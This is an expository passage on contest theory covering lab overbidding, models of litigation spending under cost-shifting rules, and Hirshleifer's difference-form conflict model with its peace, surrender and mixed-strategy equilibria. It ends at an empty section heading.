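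Dickson and colleagues offer an explanation for overspending that does not require players to make mistakes or be spiteful. They assume that each extra unit of the prize is worth less to a player than the one before. Two players then together spend more than a small prize is worth if, at an equal split, one more unit of the prize is worth more to each of them than two units of effort. If the prize is large enough, they spend less than it is worth. This could explain why people overspend in laboratories while lobbyists spend so little on very valuable favours. The explanation seems more convincing for a share of a public budget than for an experiment with small amounts of cash, since a dollar won should be worth about as much to subjects as a dollar kept.

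Risk aversion can't explain overbidding, because it usually lowers spending in theory, and risk-averse subjects spend less in experiments. The same is true of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one enjoys equal gains. People also tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. That might make them spend too much against 14 rivals, but Sheremeta calculates that against one rival it should make them spend only about half the equilibrium amount.

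Mistakes probably explain the largest part of overbidding, since they account for the effects of both the budget and the number of players. The bids for a prize of zero suggest that at least some people also overbid because they enjoy winning.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

In *Overbidding in contests*, Sylwestrzak (2025) ran an online experiment with 222 people in teams of three. Each person received 1,000 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and two teams competed for 3,000 tokens. Team members can free ride on each other, so the predicted spending is 250 per team. Teams spent an average of 1,371 when one team won the whole prize and 1,466 when the two teams split it in proportion to their spending.

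Loyalty to teammates might explain some of this, but not all of it, because a team that acted as a single player would spend only 750. Teams spent close to 1,500, which is again about what they would spend if all three members chose at random. Spending fell over the rounds, as it would if people were learning. The pleasure of being the sole winner can't be the main cause here, because teams spent slightly more when there was no sole winner, although that difference came mostly from the first five rounds.

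Sylwestrzak also pre-filled the answer box with a bid of one token, which subjects could change. Average spending then fell to 1,176 when the teams shared the prize. When one team took the whole prize, spending was higher with the pre-filled bid than without it.

Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, studied contests in which losers care who beats them. For instance, a party that expects to finish third in an election may still badly want one rival to lose. They designed a three-player contest of this kind and an ordinary lottery with the same equilibrium efforts. In each contest, two players had more at stake than the third. Total spending in the ordinary lottery was above the equilibrium, as usual. When losers cared who won, the two players with more at stake spent close to the equilibrium amount, and total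 spending was not statistically different from the prediction. A fixed bonus for winning should have raised spending equally in both contests, so a simple taste for winning doesn't explain this result either.

### Avoiding the contest

Subjects can do much better if they have a way to cooperate. When Cason and colleagues let two rivals talk, the rivals usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Kimbrough and colleagues offered subjects a coin flip as an alternative to fighting. Many took it, including some who were stronger than their opponents and would have had a better than even chance in the contest. Subjects often accepted the flip even when the loser could still fight.

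## What two parties spend on a lawsuit

Tullock once wrote that flipping a coin would be more cost-effective than the typical American jury trial. He had trained as a lawyer, and he saw a lawsuit as a contest much like lobbying. The plaintiff (the party who sues) and the defendant compete by paying for lawyers, expert witnesses and searches for evidence.

Tullock compared adversarial and inquisitorial courts in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (1975) and again in his book *Trials on Trial* (1980). In an adversarial system, such as the American or English one, the parties find and present the evidence, and a judge or jury decides which side wins. In an inquisitorial system, which is usual in continental Europe, the judge leads the investigation. Tullock thought the inquisitorial system was cheaper and more accurate.

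### Tullock's case against party-led trials

Zywicki's *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* quotes in full Tullock's one-paragraph argument about accuracy. Tullock supposes that each party provides 45 per cent of the resources in an American trial and the government provides the other 10. One party is in the wrong and spends its share trying to mislead the court, so 55 per cent of the resources support the correct result and 45 per cent oppose it. In an inquisitorial trial, the government might provide 90 per cent and each party 5, so 95 per cent would support the correct result.

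Tullock made these percentages up for illustration. He also admitted that his belief in the accuracy of European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics.

Tullock's argument about cost is closer to the contest model. When one party hires a better lawyer, he wrote, "the benefit to my case and the injury to the other case are identical". The other party then hires a better lawyer too, and their effects cancel out. Tullock believed that the full cost of American litigation, including courthouses and the time of witnesses and jurors, was about as large as the sums at stake. An inquisitorial judge has a reason to call only useful witnesses, because the judge has to sit through all the testimony.

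Tullock gave two reasons why the adversarial system had survived. One was habit, since he regarded the trial as a relic of trial by battle, with lawyers in place of the champions who fought for each side. The other was that lawyers profited from it, and he predicted that many would have to find other work, such as selling vacuum cleaners, if America changed systems.

### Replies to Tullock

The journal that had published Tullock's article printed two comments on it in 1977. McChesney (1977), in *On the Procedural Superiority of a Civil Law System*, addressed the claim that continental procedure was better. Ordover and Weitzman (1977), in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials*, opened with a passage defending the clash between parties as the easiest way for a judge to see the whole truth. The passage compares a court to a parliament, which needs an opposition, and calls a process run entirely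 on the judge's initiative "a trial without a trial". Tullock published a reply to both.

The parliamentary comparison is a reason to doubt Tullock's arithmetic, because he counted everything spent by the party in the wrong as sabotage. A defendant who is in the wrong overall may still expose a false claim about the size of the damage. And a court can't know at the start which party's spending to ignore.

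Zywicki adds that judges may not try very hard to discover the truth. A longer investigation is tedious for a judge, who suffers little from a wrong decision, and an appeal court can't easily tell what evidence the judge failed to look for. Lawyers build their reputations by winning, so they have a strong reason to keep looking. Judges may also come to expect guilt if most of the defendants they see are guilty.

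The experiments that Zywicki reviews support some of this. People in the role of inquisitorial judges tended to stop searching once they thought they knew enough, while lawyers with a weak case worked harder. Party-led investigation was better at uncovering facts that were hard to find or that one party was hiding, but in other situations it did not consistently produce more information. Extra facts don't help the court if they leave the verdict unchanged.

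Zywicki has little doubt that adversarial trials cost more. He writes that "We have no idea" whether lawyers reveal the truth more often than they obscure it, and he thinks defenders of the more expensive system have yet to show that it is worth the money. His view seems fair, although it is much weaker than Tullock's conclusion. The economist William Shughart objects that Tullock's complaints about error, rent seeking and corruption also apply to the continental system.

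### Adding the merits of the case

Later economists calculated what the parties would spend by putting the merits of the case into Tullock's success function. Let F be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the facts and the law favour the plaintiff. If the plaintiff spends x and the defendant spends y, the plaintiff wins with probability

Fx / (Fx + (1 − F)y)

When F is 0.8, each unit that the plaintiff spends counts for as much as four of the defendant's. Suppose the parties are fighting over a sum V and each pays its own costs. The condition for the plaintiff's best spending is now

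V·F(1 − F)·y / (Fx + (1 − F)y)² = 1

The defendant's condition is the same with x in place of y on the top line, so both can hold only if x = y. The bottom line is then just x², which gives

x = y = F(1 − F)V

For a stake of 100, the results are as follows.

| Merit (F) | Each party spends | Total | Plaintiff's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 95% |

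A party with a poor case spends as much as one with a good case, because a 1 per cent increase in either party's spending raises that party's odds of winning by 1 per cent. If the two are spending equal amounts, an extra unit of spending is therefore worth the same to both.

The parties spend most when the case is close. Katz explains why in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, using a model in which the court's decision depends on the merits, both parties' arguments, and chance, such as the judge's mood. Small chance effects are more common than large ones, so one more argument is more likely to change the outcome of a close case than a lopsided one. Katz's model gives the formula above under particular assumptions about chance and about how money turns into arguments.

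The formula supports Tullock's complaint about cost but not his complaint about accuracy. The two parties' spending cancels out, so the plaintiff wins with probability F, as if each had spent a penny. The party in the wrong wastes money without making the court less accurate, because the other party matches its spending and the court gives some weight to the merits.

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, similarly define a result as just if the plaintiff's success equals the defendant's true degree of fault. A defendant who is 80 per cent at fault should lose 80 per cent of the claim, or lose 80 per cent of the time. They conclude that both justice and low cost depend on how decisive effort is compared with fault. If we raise x and y to the power r in the formula, each party spends rF(1 − F)V. When r is 1 or below, the plaintiff's chance of winning is still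 F, so raising r within this range increases spending without changing that chance.

This changes if one party can commit to its spending first, which Hirshleifer and Osborne also consider. Suppose r = 1, F = 0.8 and the stake is 100. If the plaintiff visibly spends 25 at the start, the defendant gains nothing by spending, so the plaintiff wins for certain and the total cost falls from 32 to 25. If the defendant goes first, its best choice is to spend 6.25. The plaintiff responds with about 10.9, and the defendant's chance of winning drops from 20 to 12.5 per cent. Both trials are cheaper than the original one but less just by Hirshleifer and Osborne's definition.

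The example fits Katz's general result that, at the equilibrium, a little more spending by the favourite makes the underdog spend less, and only extra spending by the underdog leads the other party to spend more. Lawyers often claim that spending by either party provokes the other to spend more.

### Giving the judge more weight

Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the choice between the two systems as a matter of degree. The court gives a weight I to what the judge finds independently and a weight 1 − I to the contest between the parties. If the parties have equally effective lawyers and r = 1, each spends

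(1 − I)V/4

In a purely adversarial system, I is zero and the parties together spend half the stake. With I at 0.6 and a stake of 100, each spends 10 instead of 25, so their combined spending falls from 50 to 20. They also spend less if the court examines their evidence more strictly and throws more of it out. The judge's investigation also costs money, so the net saving is less than 30.

Parisi then adds the possibility, missing from the formula with F, that the parties' evidence helps the court reach the right answer. Their efforts can then benefit society, even though one party's gain is always the other's loss. He concludes that neither pure system is likely to be best, and suggests that this may be why real systems have been converging. American and English courts use strict rules of evidence to limit what the parties can spend money on, while continental judges increasingly act on the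 parties' requests.

In Parisi's model, the parties should have more control in cases where a mistake would do more harm to society. He notes that this seems to favour adversarial procedure for criminal trials. Continental countries have instead given the parties more control in civil cases and kept the judge in charge of criminal ones, possibly because they need to deal with criminal cases quickly.

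### Making the loser pay

So far each party has paid its own costs whatever the result, an arrangement known as the American rule. Under the English rule, the loser pays both parties' costs. The plaintiff's payoff, with p as its chance of winning, becomes

pV − (1 − p)(x + y)

Suppose the merits are equal, so that both parties spend x and each wins half the time. One more unit of spending raises a party's chance of winning by r/(4x). Winning is now worth V + 2x, because the winner also avoids both bills. But the extra unit costs only one half on average, because a party that wins gets it back. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

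(r/4x)(V + 2x) = 1/2, and so x = rV / (2(1 − r))

| Decisiveness (r) | Each spends, own costs | Each spends, loser pays | Plaintiff's expected gain, loser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 18.75 | 150 | −100 |
| 1 | 25 | no limit | none |

With a stake of 100 and r = 0.5, making the loser pay both sides' costs raises each party's spending from 12.5 to 50. Spending quadruples because the difference between winning and losing doubles from 100 to 200 and the expected price of a unit of effort halves. The plaintiff wins 100 half the time and pays 100 half the time, so it breaks even on average. With r above 0.5, a plaintiff with an even chance of winning would lose money on average by suing.

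Farmer and Pecorino published this limit in 1999. Osório and Luppi (2019) point out in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality* that it is awkward for the model. Economists usually set r = 1 because the algebra is easy, and the model then predicts that no case would ever come to trial under the English rule, although many do.

Osório and Luppi's solution is to let bad arguments help the other side. A fraction a of the plaintiff's arguments is sound, as is a fraction b of the defendant's, and each party can use the unsound part of the other's case. The plaintiff wins with probability

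(ax + (1 − b)y) / (x + y)

The plaintiff's chance of winning stays between 1 − b and a, however much it spends. If two-thirds of each party's arguments are sound and the stake is 100, each spends about 8.3 when paying its own costs and 25 when the loser pays. Under the loser-pays rule, the plaintiff's expected gain is then 25, so suing is worthwhile. But the limits on its chance have this effect largely by making money less decisive. When the parties are equally matched, a + b − 1 takes the place of r in the earlier formula. If more than three-quarters of each party's arguments are sound, the plaintiff again expects to lose money when the loser pays. Osório and Luppi find that two parties with strong arguments are unlikely to fight under the English rule.

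Real courts solve this more simply by limiting how much the winner can recover. Parisi, Luppi and Guerra (2017), in *Gordon Tullock and the Virginia School of Law and Economics*, explain such limits as a way to stop spending from escalating. Suppose the loser pays at most 10 towards the winner's costs. Winning is then worth 120 more than losing, instead of 100, and each party bears any of its own spending above 10 even if it wins. With r = 1, each party spends 30, compared with 25 under the American rule.

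### Which cases reach court

The English rule has a larger effect on spending when one party has a better case. By the same method, the two parties together spend rV/(1 − r) under this rule whatever the merits, and each party's share of the total equals its chance of winning. With r = 0.5, a stake of 100 and F = 0.8, the plaintiff spends about 94 and the defendant about 6, and the plaintiff wins 94 per cent of the time. If the parties pay their own costs instead, each spends 8 and the plaintiff wins 80 per cent of the time.

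Chen (2018), in *Essays on Civil Litigation and Contest Theory*, shows that this pattern holds for a wide range of success functions, not just Tullock's. Shifting more of the costs to the loser makes the result more predictable but typically raises total spending. This matters because it is hard to know which success function is closest to a real court, as *The interaction of emotions and cost-shifting rules in civil litigation* (2022) acknowledges.

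The defendant in this example would not go to court, because it would expect to pay about 188 in damages and costs there and could end the matter by paying the 100. Under this version of the English rule, a plaintiff sues only if its chance of winning is at least r, and a defendant fights only if that chance is at most 1 − r. With r = 0.25, a case reaches court when the plaintiff's chance of winning is between 25 and 75 per cent.

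Parisi and colleagues describe a similar result by Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim. As courts let winners recover more of their costs, frivolous claims and very strong claims both drop out, leaving balanced cases, where a ruling does the most to clarify the law. They call this a hidden virtue of the English rule and suggest that it may lower the total cost of litigation. But with r = 0.25 and no limit on recovery, the parties to a contested case spend 33.3 in total under the English rule and at most 12.5 under the American one, so more than 60 per cent of cases would have to drop out before total spending fell.

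Whether a claim is worth bringing also depends on its size. Suppose each party's lawyer charges a fixed 300. A plaintiff with a 5 per cent chance of winning 10,000 expects to gain 200 under the American rule, where each party pays its own costs, but to lose 70 under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs. A plaintiff with a 95 per cent chance of winning 250 expects to lose money under the American rule but to gain about 208 under the English rule. Parisi and colleagues report the same pattern from work by Luppi and Parisi, in which long shots with high stakes reach court only under the American rule and strong claims for small sums only under the English rule.

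Some litigants are not trying to make money. Chen mentions an American divorce in which the husband spent millions to keep his wife from getting a painting that sold for less than half a million. In his analysis, hostility between the parties strengthens the effects of cost shifting.

### Settlement and arbitration

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, which these models mostly leave out. With equal merits, r = 0.5, a stake of 100 and each side paying its own costs, the plaintiff expects to gain 37.5 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 62.5. Both would do better to settle for any amount between those figures. Under the English rule, the range widens to between 0 and 100, so the parties have more to gain by settling but also more to bargain over.

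In *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules*, Gong and McAfee add a round of bargaining before the spending contest. They find that the English rule usually makes the settlement less fair and benefits whoever makes the offer. In the model, lawyers always gain from the rule because it raises the stakes of a trial.

Two parties who agree about their prospects should always settle, so the cases that go to trial must differ from the average. Perhaps both parties are too optimistic. If 100 is at stake, and each party thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and expects to spend 25 on the trial, the plaintiff will not accept less than 55 and the defendant will not offer more than 45. Katz defends leaving settlement out by arguing that parties can't bargain sensibly until they have some idea of what a trial would cost and who would win. Many parties also settle only after spending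 heavily on trial preparation.

Arbitration is another way to avoid court. Tullock (2005), in *Law and Economics*, suggests that arbitrators who earn fees may handle contract disputes better than courts do. Deffains, Demougin and Desrieux (2016), in *Choosing ADR or Litigation*, show that arbitration can cost more in total than court, even if each argument is cheaper to make. Suppose the cost of making arguments rises in proportion to their number in arbitration, but with the square of their number in court. With equal merits and a stake of 100, each party spends 25 in arbitration. In court, each further argument costs more than the last, so the parties make fewer of them and each spends 12.5, plus any fixed fees.

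### The value of a correct ruling

Tullock's contest treats a lawsuit as a fight over a fixed sum, but people outside the case also benefit if the court decides correctly. They can see what the law requires and sign contracts with more confidence that a court will enforce them. In *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, Posner therefore judges a procedure by the cost of its mistakes plus the cost of running it. By that standard, lawyers' fees are wasted only if they prevent too few mistakes to justify the expense.

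The parties may even spend too little. Suppose two neighbours are fighting over 1,000, and the ruling will settle the same question for 10,000 other households. If r = 1 and each pays their own costs, they spend at most 500 between them, because neither has any reason to consider the other households. An inquisitorial judge could consider those households and investigate further, but would gain little personally from doing so.

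## When success depends on the difference in effort

In Tullock's formula, a side whose rival spends nothing can win the whole prize by spending any amount, however small. Hirshleifer objected in 1989 that, under this formula, rivals with something to fight over would never leave each other alone and weak countries would never surrender without resisting, though both sometimes happen.

Under the ratio form, peace can't be an equilibrium, because if neither side spends anything, either could win everything by spending a penny. Surrender by one side can't be an equilibrium either. If side 2 spends nothing, side 1 wins everything with any positive effort, so it can always gain by spending less. But once side 1's effort is tiny, side 2 does better to resist.

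Hirshleifer also doubted that a side which gives up would lose everything. Even without resistance, the winner has to use resources to find and extract the spoils. A country might therefore sensibly surrender to an enemy it has no hope of appeasing.

### The logistic form

Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the gap between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

The number k measures how sensitive the result is to the gap in effort. When side 2 spends 100, side 1's chances of winning are as follows, with the ratio form at r = 3 for comparison.

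| Side 1's effort | k = 0.02 | k = 0.04 | Ratio form, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| 50 | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 73% | 88% | 77% |
| 200 | 88% | 98% | 89% |

The logistic curve is steepest where the efforts are equal, whereas the ratio curve is always steepest while a side is still behind. Hirshleifer thought the logistic form matched military experience, in which an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where the steepest point was close to equal forces. Dupuy attributed the small difference to the German army's greater effectiveness.

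Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons stay effective. The difference form should fit better where the losers have places to hide, information is poor and the winners get tired. Sun (2025), in *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise*, adds that defenders had the advantage in medieval Europe and the First World War. The difference form gives some chance of success to a side that spends nothing, but the armies in the trenches were spending a great deal, so this is weaker support for the form than it seems.

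### When neither side fights

The logistic form makes peace possible because a small effort now buys only a small advantage. Side 1's chance of winning rises with its effort at the rate

k·p₁·(1 − p₁)

which is never more than k/4, its value when the sides are level. One more unit of effort therefore adds at most kV/4 to expected winnings, and costs 1. If

V ≤ 4/k

effort never pays for itself, and each side should spend nothing whatever the other does.

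Hirshleifer gives V = 4/k as the condition for neither side to spend anything, but the result also holds for smaller prizes. In his example, k = 0.04 and the prize is 100, which is exactly 4/k. Each side spends nothing and has a payoff of 50, compared with 25 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Ewerhart (2021) confirms in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that when the sides value the prize differently, both valuations have to be at or below 4/k.

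In the difference form, doubling the prize can therefore turn peace into a fight, whereas in the ratio form it doubles everyone's effort and leaves the fraction wasted unchanged. Better weapons can also start a fight. If both sides' weapons become twice as effective, k doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 and the limit for peace falls from 100 to 50, so two sides that each value the prize at 75 stop being peaceful. In the ratio form, the improvements would cancel out. Ewerhart concludes that progress in weaponry often starts conflicts in this model and less often ends them.

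### When one side surrenders

Now suppose that side 1 values the prize at 400 and side 2 values it at 100, with k still at 0.04. Side 2 spends nothing, because its valuation is no more than 4/k. Side 1 should add effort until one more unit brings in exactly 1:

400 × 0.04 × p₁(1 − p₁) = 1

This gives p₁ = 0.933, and the logistic formula then gives an effort of 65.8. Side 2's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, is 0.067.

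In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and the same valuations, side 1 would spend 64 and side 2 would spend 16.

| | Difference form, k = 0.04 | Ratio form, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts | 65.8 and 0 | 64 and 16 |
| Chances of winning | 93.3% and 6.7% | 80% and 20% |
| Payoffs | 307.4 and 6.7 | 256 and 4 |

Side 1 exerts almost the same effort under both forms, but side 2 does better by giving up under the difference form than by fighting under Tullock's ratio form. The total loss, which is the effort plus the expected loss from the prize going to the side that values it less, is also smaller under the difference form, at about 86 compared with 140 under the ratio form.

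But peace can also produce a large loss by this measure. With k = 0.01, neither side spends anything, and the side that values the prize at 100 gets it half the time. The expected loss is half of 300, or 150, which is more than the loss from the Tullock contest. The two sides could avoid this loss if the winner could sell the prize.

In Hirshleifer's example, side 2 would spend nothing even if side 1 were unarmed, which makes it an odd case of surrender. Raising side 2's valuation to 120 gives a more convincing one. Side 2 would then spend about 22 against a rival that spent nothing. Against a rival that spends 65.8, its best positive effort is about 88, with an expected loss of 3, while spending nothing gives it a payoff of 8, so it surrenders. It continues to surrender until its valuation reaches about 137.

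### Why close rivals act at random

If both sides value the prize at 150, peace is no longer stable, and no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. A side that is behind gains more from each extra unit of effort than from the one before, so if the last unit was worthwhile, the next one is too. A side's best effort, if positive, must therefore put it ahead, and both sides can't be ahead at once.

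With k = 0.04, a side's best reply is to spend about 33 more than its rival, as long as the rival spends no more than 79. Above that, catching up costs too much and the best reply is to spend nothing. Starting from a rival that spends nothing, the best replies are therefore about 33, 66, 99 and then zero, and the cycle repeats.

Hirshleifer noted that close rivals would have to choose their efforts at random, but he didn't work out the probabilities. Ewerhart and Sun (2018), in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, show that two equal rivals have exactly one equilibrium, in which each chooses at random from a finite set of efforts that includes zero. When both value the prize at 150, the efforts are zero and about 64.4. Moving from zero to 64.4 raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 93 per cent if the rival spends nothing, and from 7 to 50 per cent if the rival spends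 64.4. Either way, the gain of about 43 percentage points is worth 64.4, the same as the extra spending, so the two efforts are equally good. Each side has to choose the higher effort about 55 per cent of the time, since otherwise its rival would want to spend a little more or a little less than 64.4.

In this equilibrium, both sides spend nothing about 20 per cent of the time, both fight 30 per cent of the time, and only one fights the remaining half of the time. Their average total effort is about 70, close to the 75 they would spend under Tullock's rule with r = 1.

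When one side is stronger, but not by enough to make the other give up for good, another kind of equilibrium can arise, which Ewerhart calls insurgency. The stronger side spends a fixed amount, while the weaker side usually spends nothing and occasionally outspends it. The table below gives an example of each kind of equilibrium, all with k = 0.04.

| Valuations | Ewerhart's name | Side 1 spends | Side 2 spends |
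|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | Peace | 0 | 0 |
| 400 and 100 | Submission | 65.8 | 0 |
| 400 and 150 | Insurgency | 79 | 0 (81% of the time) or 112 (19%) |
| 150 and 150 | War | 0 (45%) or 64.4 (55%) | 0 (45%) or 64.4 (55%) |

Ewerhart suggests that cheap firearms moved native North Americans from submission towards insurgency and then war, because they reduced the weaker side's cost of fighting. These historical examples are only illustrations, and nobody has measured k for the fur trade. He also shows that the sides needn't be sophisticated to reach these odds. If each repeatedly chooses the best reply to its rival's past efforts, the frequencies of their efforts converge to the equilibrium.

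### More than two rivals

In the logistic form with n contestants, contestant i's chance of winning is e^(k·xᵢ) divided by the sum of that expression over all contestants. Ewerhart and Sun (2024) find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that when luck matters a lot or moderately, each player chooses a fixed effort, and at most one chooses more than zero. When luck matters little, there are many equilibria, in which some players choose their effort at random and others may not.

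Additional rivals can make peace easier to keep. With k = 0.04, everyone spending nothing is an equilibrium for prizes of up to 100 with two equal rivals, about 103 with three and about 127 with ten. A player who starts with one chance in ten gains little from the first units of effort, and has to spend a lot before further effort raises the chance of winning quickly. In a Tullock lottery, by contrast, total spending rises with every new player.

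As k grows, the contest becomes more like one in which the highest spender always wins. Ewerhart and Sun show that when k is large enough, at least two players sometimes spend nearly as much as the second-highest valuation, and any others drop out. The players who drop out need not be weaker. Sun calculates an equilibrium for three identical rivals with kV = 8.12. For a prize of 100, two of them spend 62.8 with probability 0.416, 31.3 with probability 0.203, and nothing the rest of the time. The third always spends nothing. About 17 per cent of the time, both active players choose the higher amount and together spend more than the prize is worth.

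### Which rules lead to which form

One way to choose between the two forms is to ask how luck enters the contest. Suppose the side that performs better wins. A side's chance of winning depends on the difference in effort if luck adds a random amount to each side's effort, and on the ratio if luck multiplies each side's effort by a random amount. Jia and colleagues describe the kinds of randomness that produce each formula exactly. The difference form therefore suits contests where the effect of luck is about the same size in big and small fights, and the ratio form suits contests where it grows with the scale of the fight.

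Another way is to list properties, or axioms, that a success function should have and see which formulas satisfy them. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, did this for both forms. His axioms require that more effort raises a contestant's chance, and that two contestants who swap efforts also swap chances. The key axiom is independence. If some contestants leave, the chances of the others must keep the same proportions, and must not depend on what the absent ones would have spent. Together these mean that everyone's chance has the form

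f(xᵢ) / (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))

for some increasing function f.

One more axiom determines the form of f. Suppose that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves all the chances unchanged, so that 10 against 20 is the same contest as 1,000 against 2,000. Then f(tx)/f(t) must equal f(x)/f(1) for every t. If we set f(1) = 1, the condition becomes f(tx) = f(t)·f(x), and the only continuous increasing functions that satisfy it are powers, xʳ, which give the ratio form. Now suppose instead that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves the chances unchanged, so that 0 against 10 is the same contest as 1,000 against 1,010. The same steps give f(x + D) = f(x)·f(D), which only exponential functions satisfy, and these give the logistic form.

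Neither axiom is easy to accept in every setting. The first treats one soldier against none the same as a million against none, and the second treats an extra ten soldiers as equally useful in a skirmish and a world war. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, also points out that the proofs need at least three contestants. The independence axiom barely restricts a contest that starts with two, the usual number in wars and lawsuits.

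Yu replaces the first axiom with a weaker one, under which only the strength that comes from effort has to scale up and down. This allows f(x) = b + xʳ, where b is a head start that a contestant has without making any effort. Peace is then possible without the difference form. With r = 1 and two equal rivals, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance at the rate 1/(4b), so neither side fights over a prize worth 4b or less. Surrender is also possible. With b = 25 and valuations of 400 and 100, side 1 makes 50 units of effort and side 2 makes none. Hirshleifer's objection about peace and surrender is therefore an objection to giving no chance to a side that makes no effort. The head start doesn't answer his separate argument about equal armies when r = 1, because the curve is then steepest at zero effort.

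Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, put the logistic form in the same family as Tullock's, since it satisfies the independence axiom. They reject that axiom because it gives a team with no chance of winning a tournament no chance of beating any other team in it. In their replacement, the logarithm of the odds in a match between two contestants equals the difference between their chances in the full contest. For two contestants, it leads to

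p₁ = ½ + ½[h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂)]

with limits at 0 and 1, where h₁ and h₂ are increasing functions. Away from those limits, the effect of one side's effort doesn't depend on how much the other spends, so each side has a best effort that it can choose without guessing what its rival will do.

Under their axiom, a team with a 1 per cent chance of winning the tournament would have a 36 per cent chance of beating one with a 60 per cent chance, which seems far too high. Under the independence axiom it would be 1.6 per cent, which may be too low. The label "difference form" is also imprecise. If h is a multiple of the logarithm of effort, the difference between h₁ and h₂ depends only on the ratio of the efforts, and the formula satisfies the scaling axiom.

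### An attempt to combine them

José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm tried to combine the two approaches in their 2007 paper *Tullock and Hirshleifer: A Meeting of the Minds*. Critics had complained that under the difference form, multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number can change their chances of winning. The obvious remedy is a function that depends only on the ratio of efforts but is still steepest where they are equal.

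Ewerhart proves that no smooth function of this kind exists if it treats both sides alike. When only the ratio matters, each 1 per cent of extra effort near equality has almost the same effect on a side's chance. But 1 per cent is a larger amount of effort when the side is already spending more, so the return on each unit is already falling when the sides draw level. According to Ewerhart, Alcalde and Dahm got around this by giving up smoothness. For example, the side that spends less could win with probability

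½ × (lower effort / higher effort)ʳ

With r above 1, the curve gets steeper until the sides are equal and flatter afterwards, and its curvature jumps at that point.

A combination like this still doesn't allow peace. If only the ratio of efforts matters, then against a rival who makes no effort, the smallest effort works as well as the largest. Either any effort at all gives a sudden advantage, which breaks the peace, or no amount of effort gives any advantage over that rival.

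### What data can settle

Researchers can seldom observe effort, so data may not be a better guide than axioms. Jia and colleagues describe studies that use casualties or troop numbers instead, which leaves out morale, intelligence and supplies. Effort also depends on how the contest is going. In a study of professional basketball, Jia removed games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players when the result is clear. He also removed games after 31 March, when some teams had nothing left to play for.

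Even with good data, the formulas are hard to tell apart. In the 1960s, one comparison of the logistic curve with a similar curve based on the normal distribution favoured the normal version, and another favoured the logistic. A later study of the 1986 National League baseball season found almost no difference. Both curves depend on the difference between the sides' strengths, so these tests couldn't have settled Hirshleifer's question. Jia and colleagues recommend comparing models by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probability of the observed results under one model to their probability under the other. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result will still be inconclusive if the data contain too little evidence.

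The ratio and logistic forms differ only in how effort enters the odds:

ratio: log of the odds = r × (log x₁ − log x₂)

logistic: log of the odds = k × (x₁ − x₂)

If the contests in a data set are all about the same size, then for any k in the logistic form, some r in the ratio form gives almost the same probabilities of winning. With efforts near 100, for instance, r = 4 is almost the same as k = 0.04. A side that spends 90 against 100 wins 39.6 per cent of the time under the ratio form and 40.1 per cent under the logistic. It would take tens of thousands of such contests to detect the difference. At 45 against 50, the ratio form still gives 39.6 per cent but the logistic gives 45 per cent, and a few hundred contests would be enough. Researchers who want to distinguish the two forms therefore need contests of very different sizes in which luck works in the same way. These may be hard to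 find, since luck may work differently in a border skirmish than in a world war.

The independence axiom is easier to test with more than two contestants. Researchers can estimate the chances of winning with and without some contestants and see whether the proportions between the remaining contestants' chances change. Jia and colleagues report that the axiom seems to fail in many real contests, which is evidence against both the ratio and the logistic forms.

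Predictions of peace and surrender are the hardest to check because they depend on what a small effort achieves against a rival who makes none. Records of battles and lawsuits contain few such cases and usually leave out disputes in which nobody made any effort.

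## How two sides divide resources between production and fighting

In the contests so far, the size of the prize did not depend on how hard the rivals fought for it. But soldiers could be growing crops, and steel for guns could be made into ploughs, so two sides that fight more may have less to fight over. Hirshleifer modelled this choice between producing and fighting in 1988 and kept returning to it. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, he describes production and predation as two ways of making a living, and cites a campaigner of the 1890s who wanted Kansas farmers to "raise less corn and raise more hell".

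### The simplest case

Caruso, in *A Survey of Theoretical Economic Models of Conflict*, sets out the model. Side 1 has resources R₁. It spends x₁ of them on fighting and uses the rest for production, and side 2 does the same with R₂. In the simplest version, one unit of resources produces one unit of output, and joint output is the sum:

Y = (R₁ − x₁) + (R₂ − x₂)

All of this output goes into a common pool, and the success function divides it. With r = 1, side 1's income is

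x₁/(x₁ + x₂) × (R₁ + R₂ − x₁ − x₂)

Multiplying this out gives

(R₁ + R₂)·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

which is exactly side 1's payoff in a Tullock contest for a prize of R₁ + R₂. Each side in that contest spends a quarter of the prize, so here each side fights with

x = (R₁ + R₂)/4

The two sides use half of their combined resources for fighting and split what the other half produces. The initial division of resources does not affect this outcome, as long as the poorer side starts with at least a quarter of the total.

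### The paradox of power

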